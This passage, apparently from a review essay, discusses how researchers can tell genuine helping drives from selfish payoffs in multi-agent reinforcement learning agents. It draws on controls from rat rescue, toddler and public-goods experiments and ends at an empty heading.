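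The selfish agents failed to cooperate even though cooperation could have brought them higher rewards. By the conditions above, Grim Trigger is stable in this game because γ = 0.9 is greater than 2/4, but Win-Stay, Lose-Shift would need γ to be greater than 2/2 = 1. Geng and colleagues found Grim Trigger fragile when agents occasionally act at random, which may partly explain the failure. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different learning algorithms.

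Baker's result complicates any comparison between an agent with a social drive and a selfish baseline. During training, the drive can lead the agent to a way of gaining from cooperation that a selfish learner never finds. The two agents then behave differently because of the drive, but the first may now keep cooperating only because it is repaid. It could still abandon a partner that cannot repay it.

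### Shared surroundings

An environment can reward an agent for helping even if no partner remembers the help. In a snowdrift game that Tang and colleagues used, clearing a pile of snow lowers the agent's payoff by 4 but gives every agent 6, including the one that did the work. The agent that clears the snow gains 2, although it would gain 6 if another agent did the job. A count of cleared piles therefore wouldn't be a reliable measure of kindness, because a selfish agent also gains by clearing them.

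The return can also come later. Geng and colleagues study a world with a productive state, in which help is worth bA to the receiver, and a degraded state, in which it is worth only bB. Any defection leads to the degraded state in the next round. Agents that help in both states will keep doing so if

γ > c/(bA − bB)

With c = 1, bA = 4 and bB = 2, γ must exceed 0.5. Designers may add pastures that can be overgrazed or rivers that silt up for realism, and so give every agent a selfish reason to behave well. They can reveal this payoff by letting only the partner benefit and keeping the helper's own surroundings the same whatever it does.

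### A partner worth keeping alive

A partner may be useful simply because it is alive. It may guard the den, know where the predators are, or join the hunt, as the forager did once it was fed. It doesn't need to remember the gift or know who gave it, so the giver can still benefit when agents can't retaliate or identify each other.

A designer can make a partner's survival benefit the helper by adding predators, or by limiting each agent's view so that two agents together see more than one does alone. The designer can then test whether helping depends on that benefit by pairing the helper with a partner that has nothing to offer, like the lame forager, or by giving the helper the same protection and information whether or not its partner survives.

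Baker's Oasis comes close to this case. Three agents each get a reward of 1 for every step they stay alive and a large penalty for dying, but there is only enough food for two. They can attack each other. When the agents were selfish, all three died about equally often. Agents that had trained with random and uncertain preferences showed signs of forming pairs, and in some settings the third agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths. An ally helped an agent hold the food. A researcher who watched only how the allies treated each other could easily take the alliance for friendship and miss its effect on the third agent.

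### Punishment for defecting

A selfish agent gains by cooperating if others punish defection heavily enough. Tang and colleagues calculate the necessary fine in a public goods game. Five agents can each put 1 unit into a common pot, which the program triples and divides equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own unit, so it loses 0.4. If each of the other four agents fines a defector by δ, an agent does better by contributing when 4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1.

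In simulations, the agents cooperated fully at fines of 0.3 or more, whatever the cost to the punisher, up to the tested maximum of 1.4. At a fine of 0.2, they did so only if punishing cost no more than 0.4. The fines were built into the method, in which a neural network estimated which actions harmed the agent most and a fixed rule set the penalty. Standard learners that could punish as an ordinary action often failed to use it well. The choice of which actions to fine matters a great deal. When Tang and colleagues replaced the trained network with a random one in a coin-collecting game, the group's reward fell from 24.6 to 0.01.

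Reputation can further increase cooperation. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) studies populations whose members choose their partners and can punish them. Cooperation was highest when reputations reflected both how agents played and whom they punished.

A researcher can build punishment into an environment as a penalty for collisions or a guard that expels thieves. If agents have a general ability to attack, they may also learn to use it against those that wronged them. A researcher can switch off the penalty, or let agents learn that in some places nobody can punish them. In the games of Tang and colleagues where agents see only part of the map, an agent can punish only those within view. A selfish agent could therefore learn to defect only when no other agent can see it.

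### Rewards based on shared genes

Some studies build cooperation directly into the reward. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, give each agent a string of artificial genes. The relatedness h of two agents is the fraction of positions at which their genes match. Each agent is then rewarded by

own payoff + h × partner's payoff

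Biologists use Hamilton's rule to explain why animals help their relatives. It predicts help when relatedness times benefit exceeds cost (h·b > c). In the main experiment, 64 agents, one for each possible string of six two-valued genes, played prisoner's dilemmas against all the others. They could recognise each opponent but not see its genes. With c = 1 and b = 2, for example, the rule predicts that an agent will help an opponent that shares four of its six genes (4/6 × 2 = 1.33) but not one that shares two (2/6 × 2 = 0.67). The agents' behaviour matched the rule, and without the gene-based term they all defected.

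The discount factor was 0, so later returns could not influence the agents. The helping inequality therefore reduces to w·b > c, with relatedness as the drive weight w, which is Hamilton's rule. The reward directly favours helping relatives under this condition. The experiment shows that the agents learned whom to help from reward alone, but it gives little evidence about whether caring for kin would arise without a relatedness term in the reward. The designers built in the tendency to help relatives, which natural selection produces in evolution.

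In a second experiment, agents could not tell opponents apart, so they had to treat everyone alike. Rosseau and colleagues placed them in eight communities of eight genetically identical agents. Some networks had most links inside the communities, and others had more links between them. The gene-based reward increased cooperation, especially where agents mostly met relatives and where helpers gave up little relative to the benefit they provided. Some cooperation also appeared without that reward. This may be because the agents explored too little, as in the single meetings that Geng and colleagues studied, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

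The idea of rewarding agents by kinship predates the work of Rosseau and colleagues. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) contrasts it with the usual arrangement, in which agents cooperate fully within a team and not at all outside it. Rosseau and colleagues propose to move their version to a larger world with scarce food, fighting and reproduction. Relatives there could also feed, guard or inform each other, so a match with Hamilton's rule would be weaker evidence that the kinship term caused the cooperation.

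### Cooperation without concern

Wolfpack and the experiments of Weis and colleagues provide good evidence that payoffs can be enough to produce cooperative behaviour, although selfish learners often miss cooperation that would increase their reward. These studies do not test whether such payoffs also produce concern for others. Leibo and colleagues say that their model covers only the part of cooperation that arises from habit. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind's summary for general readers, compares the agents to the self-interested "homo economicus" of economics.

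In one of Baker's tests, an agent watched two others play, then met one of them in the last round of the game. It usually did as that player had done, so it cooperated with a player that always cooperated, even though that player would have no chance to return the help. This comes close to help without return, but training games lasted 20 rounds on average and ended at random, so the agent could not know that this round was the last. To test for concern, a researcher would have to train the agent with a signal that marks the last round and see whether it still cooperates when the signal appears.

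## What have experiments on animals and people taught about the same problem?

Psychologists, biologists and economists have faced the same confound in studies of rats, toddlers and university students. They cannot set a drive to zero in their subjects, so they change the situation by removing one selfish reason for helping, then check whether the subjects still help.

Behavior that looks like helping can have a selfish reason. *Why help others?* (2023), a review of helping in rodents and young children, describes experiments from the 1960s in which free rats pressed a bar to help a rat hanging from a harness. A rat in a harness squeals and struggles, and Lavery and Foley (1963) found that rats would also press a bar to turn off white noise. The free rats may therefore have pressed the bar to end an unpleasant sound, which benefits them whatever its source.

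### Freeing a trapped cagemate

In *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) put a free rat in an arena with its cagemate, which was shut in a narrow tube. The free rat could tip the tube's door over to let the other out. Each pair had one session a day for 12 days, and by the end 23 of the 30 free rats regularly opened the door within minutes.

Only 5 of 40 rats did so in the control groups: 1 of 8 with a toy rat in the tube, 2 of 20 with an empty tube, and 2 of 12 with an empty tube and a cagemate loose behind a perforated screen. So neither the tube nor the presence of a cagemate explains the result. These controls matter because *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest* (2019) attributes similar behaviour in mice to interest in the restraining device.

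In another test, nine rats faced two tubes, one holding a cagemate and the other five chocolate chips. From the sixth day on, they opened both equally fast. Six rats that had a choice between a chocolate tube and an empty one opened the chocolate tube much sooner than the empty one. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues concluded that freeing a cagemate was worth about as much to a rat as chocolate. But the rats could open both tubes, so they never had to give up the chocolate to free a cagemate. They lost only the chips that the freed rat ate, 1.5 on average, and they may have failed to keep it away from the chocolate rather than chosen to share.

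Some of the seven rats that did not become openers may have been too timid to open the door, rather than indifferent. In a separate test, openers had been quicker to approach the edge of an open cage. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, dealt with differences in skill by teaching rats to open the door before the test. Their rats then opened it more often and faster for a cagemate than for an empty tube.

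### Does the rat want company?

Opening the door also gave the free rat a companion. That company counts as a return R in the helping inequality, and it may be large enough to explain the rescue even if the free rat had no concern for the trapped one.

Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues had tried to rule out contact with the freed rat as the reward. They took 12 pairs through the usual 12 days, dropped three free rats that were not opening the door, and changed the arena for the other nine so that the trapped rat came out into a separate space. Over about four weeks, the nine kept opening the door for a cagemate even though they could no longer touch the freed rat. They eventually stopped opening it when the tube was empty.

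Critics, including the psychologist Alan Silberberg, pointed out that all nine rats had learned that opening the door brought them company before they were tested in the separated arrangement. Other rats that began with the separated arrangement did not learn to release their partner until contact became possible. They then kept doing so for 27 more sessions after contact had ended. Trapped rats also often went back into the tube in later sessions, so it is doubtful that they still found it distressing.

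On this account, the rats' rescues were a habit that continued after its payoff ended, just as a selfish forager with a frozen policy keeps sharing. A simple habit of opening doors can't fully explain the rescues, because the nine rats stopped opening the empty tube. The habit would have to depend on seeing a cagemate inside. However, in *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* (2020), rats that had freed others over a series of trials kept opening an empty box.

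A more direct test examined whether rats prefer to rescue another rat or just have company. Once a day for 24 days, 19 rats chose between three chambers. Entering the first chamber released a confined rat. The second held a rat that was already free, and the third was empty. The subject could interact with either rat through a divider for the same length of time. In the first 12 sessions, the rats chose the free companion 48% of the time, the confined one 30% and the empty chamber 23%. In the last 12, no rat chose the confined companion most often.

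This is good evidence against a strong wish to rescue. It is weaker evidence against sympathy, since a rat that finds another's distress unpleasant has a reason to visit the calm companion instead. Such a rat may have a working sympathy drive and still not help, like Byrnes's sympathetic agent that looks away.

Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues found that rats in a maze preferred releasing a rat from a pool of water to releasing one already on dry ground, which looks like a preference for relieving distress. In five further experiments, the researchers traced it to two other rewards, the company of the released rat and being near the pool.

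*Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* (2016) provides a different kind of evidence for the empathy account. Rats given an anti-anxiety drug opened a tube for chocolate but not for a trapped cagemate, so they could still work the door. If rats open the tube only for company, the drug should not have stopped them, unless it also made company less attractive. But the result is equally consistent with rats helping to calm themselves and with rats helping out of concern for the cagemate.

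### Release into another room

Cox and Reichel (2019), in *Rats display empathic behavior independent of the opportunity for social interaction*, tested whether rats would help another rat without gaining contact with it. One rat stood in water while an observer sat on a dry platform beside a chain. Pulling the chain opened a door that let the wet rat into a dry compartment, but not into the observer's. The observers learned to pull the chain.

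In *Neuronal, affective, and sensory correlates of targeted helping behavior*, Cox, Brown and colleagues (2024) ran the task, in which an observer rat can pull a chain to release a wet partner, with 21 male pairs and 21 female pairs for 20 trials over ten days. The observers pulled the chain faster from the second day on than on the first. The partners shared a home cage, but their later reunion there did not reward pulling the chain, because the experimenter released the wet rat after five minutes if the observer had not.

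These experiments make it unlikely that company is the only reason rats help. Company still seems to matter, since Cox and Reichel found that rats would work harder for social contact than to release a partner. We therefore learn more by measuring the most effort a rat will make to free its partner than by counting rescues, as with the simulated foragers.

The observer may still be acting for its own sake. In the theory that Cox and colleagues use, the other rat's distress makes the observer distressed too, and the observer relieves its own distress by ending the other rat's. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues also left this possibility open, concluding that rats act to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". Removing later contact between the rats can't show whose distress the observer is acting to end.

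### Ants and unconscious mice

Ants rescue each other too. If an experimenter ties an ant down with a nylon thread and partly buries it in sand, its nestmates dig away the sand, pull at its legs and bite the thread. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?* (2021), a review of such behaviour, notes that the rats' digging and biting at the tube looked strikingly similar.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2012) used the ants to argue, in *Pro-sociality without empathy*, that rescue alone is not evidence of empathy. An ant could rescue a nestmate through a fixed response to a distress signal, without feeling anything or understanding what the nestmate needs. Rats may still have empathy, but showing that they do takes evidence beyond the rescue itself, such as a rat changing what it does when the other rat's needs change.

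The ant's response may well be innate, so an innate drive to help need not involve empathy. Likewise, an experiment that traces a simulated agent's helping to a term in its reward function shows that the drive works, but not that it resembles human sympathy.

Recent studies of mice also raise the question of intention. In *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal* (2025), mice pulled on the tongues of anaesthetised cagemates, and the cagemates woke sooner. The researchers traced this effect to a circuit running from the tongue to a part of the brainstem involved in arousal. When they inhibited the circuit, tongue-pulling no longer sped up waking.

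An anaesthetised mouse can't beg, struggle or immediately reward its helper, so several selfish explanations are less plausible here than with a trapped rat. But the helper could be investigating an oddly still companion and happen to wake it. Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, asks whether such mice intend to revive their companions, and warns against reading human motives into them. The inhibited circuit suggests a way to test this, by checking whether bystanders stop dragging some companions' tongues after many chances to learn that it never wakes those companions sooner. A mouse that was trying to wake them should eventually stop, while a curious one might carry on.

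### A way out

Batson and colleagues (1981), in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?*, tried to separate concern for a victim from the wish to end one's own discomfort. They had 44 women students watch a young woman, "Elaine", apparently receive electric shocks and find them very hard to bear. The students could offer to take her place for the remaining shocks. (Elaine was an actor on videotape.)

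The experimenters varied two things. To increase empathy, they told some students that Elaine's values and interests were much like their own, and they told others that hers were quite different. They also told some students that they could leave after watching two of the ten trials, while the others expected to watch all ten. The percentages of students who offered to take Elaine's place were as follows.

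| | Elaine seems different | Elaine seems similar |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to leave | 18% | 91% |
| Hard to leave | 64% | 82% |

Students who thought Elaine was different from them mostly helped when they would otherwise have had to keep watching, while those who felt closer to her usually helped even when they could leave.

A student who only wants to feel better is in the same position as the simulated agent that can look away, and helps only if leaving would feel worse than helping. Leaving brings no relief to a student who cares about Elaine, because she is still suffering, so an easy exit should not affect whether that student helps.

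Leaving the room may not end the discomfort, though, because an experimenter cannot easily stop people from thinking about what they saw. A student who felt close to Elaine might expect to feel guilty or sad afterwards and help to avoid that. Cialdini and colleagues (1987) told some participants that a pill would temporarily keep their mood from changing, so that helping could not cheer them up, and found that those high in empathy then helped less. Later attempts to repeat this had mixed results.

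Carvalheiro, Seara-Cardoso and colleagues (2019), in *Helping Behavior in Rats (Rattus norvegicus) When an Escape Alternative Is Present*, added a dark compartment to an arena in which a free rat could release a cagemate trapped in a tube. The free rat could enter the compartment to get away from both the trapped rat and the bright light, which rats dislike. All but one of the rats that could use the compartment still learned to open the tube, but they took significantly longer than rats for which it was closed off.

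The escape explanation therefore can't account for all of the helping. The delay is harder to interpret. Some rats may have helped partly to relieve their own distress and found the dark compartment a good substitute, or they may simply have liked sitting in the dark. The trapped rat's struggling had no effect on how quickly the other opened the door, which counts against the idea that its distress drove the rescue. Offering the dark compartment to rats whose cagemate is free and calm would show how much time they spend there anyway.

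### Public-goods games with nobody to help

Economists met the same problem in experiments with money. In a typical public-goods game with four people, the experimenter multiplies the common pot by 1.6 and splits it equally, so a player gets back only 0.4 of each token they contribute. A selfish player who understands this contributes nothing. People often start by contributing around half of their tokens and give less as the game is repeated.

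Many economists explain this by saying that people care about fairness, so they contribute as long as others do and stop when they find that others are taking advantage. The rival explanation is that many players don't understand the game at first and learn to keep their money. Under either explanation, contributions would start out generous and then decline.

When computers replace the other players in a public goods game, a player's contributions benefit no one else. Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, told players that their partners were computers whose contributions were already fixed. The players still contributed, and Houser and Kurzban estimated that confusion accounted for about 54% of the cooperation in the game with human partners.

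Burton-Chellew and West (2013), in *Prosocial preferences do not explain human cooperation in public-goods games*, tested 236 people in different versions of a public-goods game. In one version, participants put money into a "black box" that paid out according to an unexplained rule. They did not know that they were playing a public-goods game or that their money went to others, yet they contributed about as much as people who knew. When Burton-Chellew and West made the benefit to others more obvious, contributions fell. In another version, the multiplier was large enough that a selfish player would earn most by contributing everything, but people contributed less than that. If players err in both directions, those who contribute more than the selfish optimum may be doing so by mistake rather than out of kindness.

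In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) had 72 people play a public-goods game with computers. The players fell into the same types that economists had found in games with people, including "conditional cooperators" who gave more when their partners gave more. People can't be fair to a computer in the relevant sense, so matching its contributions is poor evidence that they care about fairness. The players who misunderstood the game also tended to contribute more.

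Defenders of social preferences have several replies. People may bring habits from ordinary life into the laboratory and treat a computer as they would a person, in which case their play still reflects a social disposition. Houser and Kurzban's estimate also leaves almost half of the cooperation unexplained by confusion. And people share money in much simpler games, such as the dictator game, where one player divides a sum with a stranger who has no say and there is little to misunderstand. However, the player may share to avoid looking mean to the experimenter.

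*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) tested the two explanations of the decline in repeated games with 616 participants. Most experiments show players both what others contributed, which a disappointed cooperator needs to know, and what they themselves earned, which a confused learner needs to know. Burton-Chellew and Guérin separated the two kinds of information and concluded that learning from one's own earnings mattered more.

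An agent with a drive weight of zero can make the same kind of mistake as these players. The learners that cooperated in single meetings did so because they had explored too little. If a sympathetic agent shares ten meals and a selfish baseline shares six by mistake, we can't attribute all ten to the drive.

### Toddlers, help and rewards

Very young children are less likely to have learned that helping others brings rewards. In *Altruistic helping in human infants and young chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) tested 24 children aged 18 months. Researchers have since modelled a simulated task on their set-up. In one scene, an adult hanging up washing dropped a clothes peg and couldn't reach it. In the control scene, the adult threw the peg down on purpose. The children handed the peg back far more often when the adult had dropped it by accident, so they were not just picking things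 up for fun. Of the 24 children, 22 helped in at least one task. They received no reward or praise.

Young children who help an adult might do so because they like the attention or want to join in. Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012), in *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*, measured two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with arousal. When an adult needed help and got none, the children's pupils stayed wide. They narrowed when the child helped, and about as much when another adult did. A child who wanted the credit or enjoyed the act of giving should have been less satisfied to watch someone else help, so the children seem to have cared that the adult got help and not only that they gave it.

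Warneken and Tomasello (2008) also studied rewards, in *Extrinsic rewards undermine altruistic tendencies in 20-month-olds*. At first, some children got a toy each time they helped, some got praise and some got nothing. Later, when no one got anything, the children who had received toys helped 53% of the time, compared with 81% for those who had received praise and 89% for those who had received nothing.

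A child who helped only for the toy should have stopped once they noticed that the toys had ended. But the helping inequality doesn't predict that children who had been given toys would then help less than children who hadn't. In that formula, a toy adds to R, so taking it away should return a child to the same level as the children who got no toys. The children may have come to see helping as a job, or they may have been disappointed. In an ordinary simulated agent, the drive and the payoff do add up because the designer wrote them as a sum, so rewarding the agent leaves its drive weight unchanged.

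### Controls a simulation can copy

Experiments on monkeys and apes often let an animal choose between food for itself alone and the same food for itself plus some for a neighbour. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* (Marshall-Pescini, Dale and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual control, which repeats this choice with nobody in the next compartment. An animal that still picks the second option may just like the tray with more food. In a simulation, the researcher can test for a similar attraction to the object or the action by removing the neighbour and keeping the den, the berries and the sharing action. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues also complain that many experiments never check whether the animals understand what their choices do, and simulated agents need the same check.

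In a condition with no later contact, the partner gets its meal, leaves by another exit and never meets the helper again. If a helper that never learned to expect company, repayment or protection from that partner keeps helping, those benefits can't be the reason. The rats with the trapped cagemates show why the order of conditions matters. A researcher should train new agents in this condition from the start, since they are easy to produce in simulation, and compare them with agents that had contact first.

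The agent can easily walk away or turn away from the hungry neighbour. If it stays and helps, escape from an unpleasant sight does not explain its behaviour. The exit should also be available when the neighbour is well fed, to avoid the difficulty with the dark compartment. A simulation has an advantage over Batson's laboratory because the designer can make sure that the discomfort ends when the agent leaves, without guilt or memory to prolong it.

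If a neighbour looks hungry and accepts a meal but stays just as hungry, an agent that has had time to learn this and still gives as much as before isn't giving to relieve that hunger. It may be confused, acting from habit, or rewarded for the act of giving. A lame forager benefits from the meal but can't repay it, so helping one rules out repayment through the hunt as the motive. If an agent refuses to feed a neighbour that can't benefit, then the neighbour's benefit matters to it, either for the neighbour's sake or for what a well-fed neighbour does in return.

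## How can helping be made costly or unrewarded?

Before removing the payoff for helping, a researcher has to find out whether there is one. The simplest check is to train a selfish baseline, an agent in the same world with the drive weight set to zero and everything else unchanged. If the baseline learns to help and keeps helping after plenty of training, the world probably rewards helping.

In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) ran this check with two agents that play 20 rounds of a lottery. In each round, one agent chooses either a safe payoff or an even bet for both, and the program draws the bet's outcome separately for each agent. A guilt term lowers the chooser's reward if it picked the bet and its partner got less than the bet pays on average. Mehta and Shah tuned the learning algorithm on agents without guilt, then kept its settings fixed so that only the weight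 of the guilt term differed.

| Weight of the guilt term | Safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 1.118 | 46% |

The selfish agents still chose the safe payoff in 10% of rounds, probably because it was sometimes worth more than the bet. Without this baseline, a reader could attribute all of the 46% in the last row to guilt, instead of the 36 percentage points it added.

Each row comes from a single training run, so the gap between 40% and 46% may be luck. The weight of 1.118 comes from people's happiness ratings in a similar task, but its standard error is 7.39, so the ratings hardly constrain it. How much the partner gained is also unclear, because a safe choice removes its chance of a good outcome as well as a bad one. The two agents' combined return fell from 22.7 without guilt to 18.4 with the largest weight, though part of that fall may be the guilt penalty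 itself. Researchers should therefore record the partner's outcome as well as the agent's choice.

### When the selfish agent does not help

A selfish baseline that keeps its food is weaker evidence because it may have missed a way to benefit from sharing, as happened with the hunters that settled for hares.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) reports that groups of five selfish learners did badly in Clean Up, a game in which the river starts so dirty that nobody earns anything until some agent cleans it. They did badly even though an agent whose companions all refuse to clean might well gain by doing some of the work itself.

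Solving a small world exactly removes doubt about whether helping is rewarded. The researcher lists every state and works backwards from the last tick, noting the best action in each state and its value. Suppose a lame forager can feed its healthy cousin, which needs two meals in a row before it can hunt. Giving each meal reduces the forager's reward by 3, the hunt gives the forager a reward of 10 one tick after the second meal, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Once the cousin has had one meal, giving the second is worth −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6. Giving the first is therefore worth −3 + 0.9 × 6 = 2.4, while keeping both meals is worth 0.

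A selfish agent should give both meals. But an agent that shares at random on one tick in ten gives two meals in a row only one time in a hundred, and nearly all its other gifts leave it 3 worse off. It may well learn to keep its food, and an experimenter who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the environment doesn't reward helping.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, solves a one-step world of this kind. It is similar to, but much smaller than, the food-sharing experiments that Yoshida and Man ran with learning agents in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). One agent holds the only food and can eat it, pass it to a hungrier partner or do nothing. Its drive is a coupling that adds the partner's need to its own. With the coupling at zero, passing scores 0.40 less than eating, so the agent keeps the food. It switches to passing at a coupling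 of about 0.91. Passing leaves the agent with 0.54 units of energy instead of 0.79, and its partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19.

The exact method needs a fixed rule for the partner's behaviour. If the partner also learns, the researcher has to solve the world again for each policy it might learn, and a large world can't be solved exactly even once. Hughes and colleagues instead measured the payoffs of forced behaviour. In altered copies of Clean Up, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small group reward to encourage cleaning. They then compared what a cleaner and a free-rider earned for each number of other cleaners.

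An agent scripted to help would serve the same purpose in most worlds. If it collects more food for itself than a selfish learner does in the same position, the learner has missed a way that helping brings food back to the helper.

### Giving to a partner that cannot respond

The most thorough way to remove the return from helping is to give the partner no means of affecting the helper. Hughes and colleagues did this in three small games where two agents collect apples in separate rooms and can influence each other only through a button.

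In the game Dictate, all the apples start in the left room, and the left agent can press a button that sends the uneaten apples to the right room. In Give, both agents have apples, but the left agent has twice as many, and its button adds apples to the right room without reducing its own supply. The right agent has no button in either game, so it cannot repay, punish or protect the left agent.

As theory predicts, selfish agents did not press. Hughes and colleagues also trained agents with inequity aversion, a drive that lowers an agent's reward when its recent earnings differ from those of others. Agents with a penalty for being ahead, a crude model of guilt, pressed significantly more often in both games, even in Dictate, where pressing could only reduce their own payoff.

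In Give, the agent gets no reward for helping but loses almost nothing by it, so even a very weak drive can produce help. However, a selfish agent is also nearly indifferent there and may press the button by accident if it has trained too little. A small penalty for pressing would give it a reason not to. In Dictate, the agent gives up apples to help. It can eat some before pressing the button to send the rest, so when it presses shows how much it gives up. In the laboratory version, the dictator game, most people give away between 10% and 50% of their money.

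A third game, Take, lets the poorer agent remove all the apples that the richer one has not yet collected. Agents that disliked being behind removed the apples, even though they gained nothing by it. Unrewarded actions are therefore not always kind, and researchers need to check whom they benefit.

### A single meeting with no record

Isolated rooms rule out much of what makes a simulated world interesting. If agents have to move around and hunt together, the researcher can instead limit what they know of each other. Each episode pairs the helper with a new partner from a large group. They meet in a random place, and the partner has no distinguishing mark. The helper gets one chance to give. The partner then leaves for good, and the program clears both agents' memories and any trace of the gift before the next episode.

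Skipping one of these steps can let the benefits of helping return to the helper. A partner that stays for a tick may join a hunt, and a trail of berry stalks could let strangers recognise a generous agent and favour it.

Repeated meetings are also acceptable if the agents cannot see or remember earlier rounds. Mehta and Shah's agents take turns choosing for 20 rounds, but each sees only the three payoffs on offer and whose turn it is. Their networks have no memory, so neither agent can reward a considerate partner or retaliate against a reckless one.

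The selfish baseline is still necessary here, since learners that explore too little can cooperate even in single meetings.

### A private choice

An agent may help because others are watching. They might repay or punish it, which is an environment payoff, but the designer may also have given the agent a separate drive that depends on reputation. The agents in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) have such a drive, and in Clean Up they lose reward when others are more generous than they are. Once trained, they earn far more reward from apples than from this reputation term, and the study concludes that the term can't be read as a pure taste for altruism.

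Hiding the choice to help can separate sympathy from a desire for approval. The helper leaves the berries in a box that the partner opens later, with no other agent in view and no record of who filled it. The partner must not know who left them either, since it is also an observer. Setting every social drive to zero at once would not separate the two motives, because it would remove both.

The researcher then compares the most the agent will give up to help in public and in private. If it will give up 5 units in public and 3 in private, being seen is worth 2 units to it. The other 3 may reflect sympathy, provided the agent gets nothing else in return.

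The agent must be able to tell the two situations apart and must have trained in both. Otherwise it may give up the same amount to help in either one, or keep giving in private out of habit.

### A rising price

If helping still brings the agent some return, or the researcher wants to know how strong a drive is, the researcher can make the agent give up more and more to help until it stops, as the helping inequality suggests. The fullest attempt to test motive this way still appears to be a study from Google DeepMind. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao et al., 2023) argues that morally motivated behaviour should persist as the agent has to give up more for it.

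In Mao and colleagues' simulated world, a tall agent can eat any fruit, and a short agent can eat only yellow fruit. The tall agent can fetch fruit for the short one, but a desert separates the fruit patches, and a wider desert makes each trip longer. In training, the desert was either 0 cells wide or an odd number of cells wide, up to 15. Mao and colleagues then counted acts of helping at even widths from 0 to 20. Every test width except 0 was new to the agents, and the last three were wider than any in training.

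Training at many widths makes habit less likely to spoil the test, because these agents had a memory and could learn to adjust their behaviour to the width they encountered.

The tall agents had an inequity-aversion term that lowered their reward when they were ahead of the short agent. Its weight β was 0.75 for agent A, 0.5 for agent B and 0.25 for agent C. Agent A helped more than B as the desert widened, and C stopped helping altogether once helping became harder. Agents with a stronger drive thus helped more under the harder conditions.

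There was only one tall agent at each weight and no selfish baseline with a weight of zero, which would have shown whether a selfish agent gained from helping when there was no desert to cross. Comparing the three agents partly makes up for the missing baseline, since they were in the same kind of world. But the short agents were also learning, and one that trained beside a helpful partner may have become better at receiving help.

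Mao and colleagues would call one agent's behaviour more moral than another's only if the agent also remained sensitive to cost when its behaviour was morally neutral. They had not run this comparison, and they say they cannot yet conclude anything about the agents' moral cognition. Agent A may just be inflexible. They think it unlikely that their agents would behave differently if the short agent were removed.

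The empty-compartment control from the animal studies would test whether agent A makes the trip because of its partner. If it crosses 20 cells of desert even when there is no partner to feed, then its trips with a partner present are poor evidence of concern.

### A drive that changes the price

The form of the drive causes another difficulty. The printed reward for the tall agent is

fruit eaten − β × max(own running total − partner's running total, 0)

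At each step, both running totals shrink to 97.5% of their previous value, and any fruit just eaten is added. The following calculation is ours, not Mao and colleagues', and counts each fruit as 1.

If the tall agent is ahead and stays ahead, eating a fruit widens the gap by 1 now, 0.975 at the next step, 0.951 at the one after, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.975) = 40. Without discounting, the fruit's net value is therefore about 1 − 40β, which is −9 for agent C, −19 for B and −29 for A. Eating while ahead would increase total reward only if β were below 0.025, a tenth of the smallest weight in the experiment. Discounting reduces the loss but need not reverse it. With γ = 0.99, the 40 becomes about 29, and agent C still loses about 6. At β = 0.25, the accumulated penalty exceeds the value of the fruit within five steps.

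The published formula has no factor that scales down the guilt term. Mao and colleagues normalise the reward during training, but this usually rescales the whole reward without changing the balance between fruit and guilt. Hughes and colleagues, whose term they adapted, got their best results with a β of only 0.05.

Taken literally, the drive makes the partner's meals valuable and also makes the tall agent's own meals worthless or worse. Crossing the desert takes time the agent could have spent eating, but it loses nothing by this if eating while ahead is a loss. Under the formula, all three agents would therefore help at any distance for as long as they were ahead. Agent C did not, so the code may differ from the formula, or C may have learned to avoid guilt more easily by eating no more than its partner.

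Rescaling would reduce the problem but not remove it. Suppose the code divides the running totals by 40, so that the penalties from one fruit add up to β. A fruit eaten while ahead is worth 1 − β to the tall agent, and a fruit for the partner is worth β. The tall agent will give up n fruits of its own to feed its partner one if β > n(1 − β), which means n < β/(1 − β).

| β | Value of its own fruit | Fruits it will give up | The same, if its own fruit kept its full value |
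|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |

Tripling the weight makes the agent willing to sacrifice nine times as much. A factor of three comes from the greater value it places on the partner's fruit, and another factor of three comes from its having less to lose.

A drive that responds only to the partner's hunger avoids this problem because it does not change the value of the agent's own food. A researcher who wants to keep the inequity term can add a penalty for each desert cell and leave it out of the running totals. Helping then carries the same penalty for every agent, whatever its drive weight.

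### Tests since 2025

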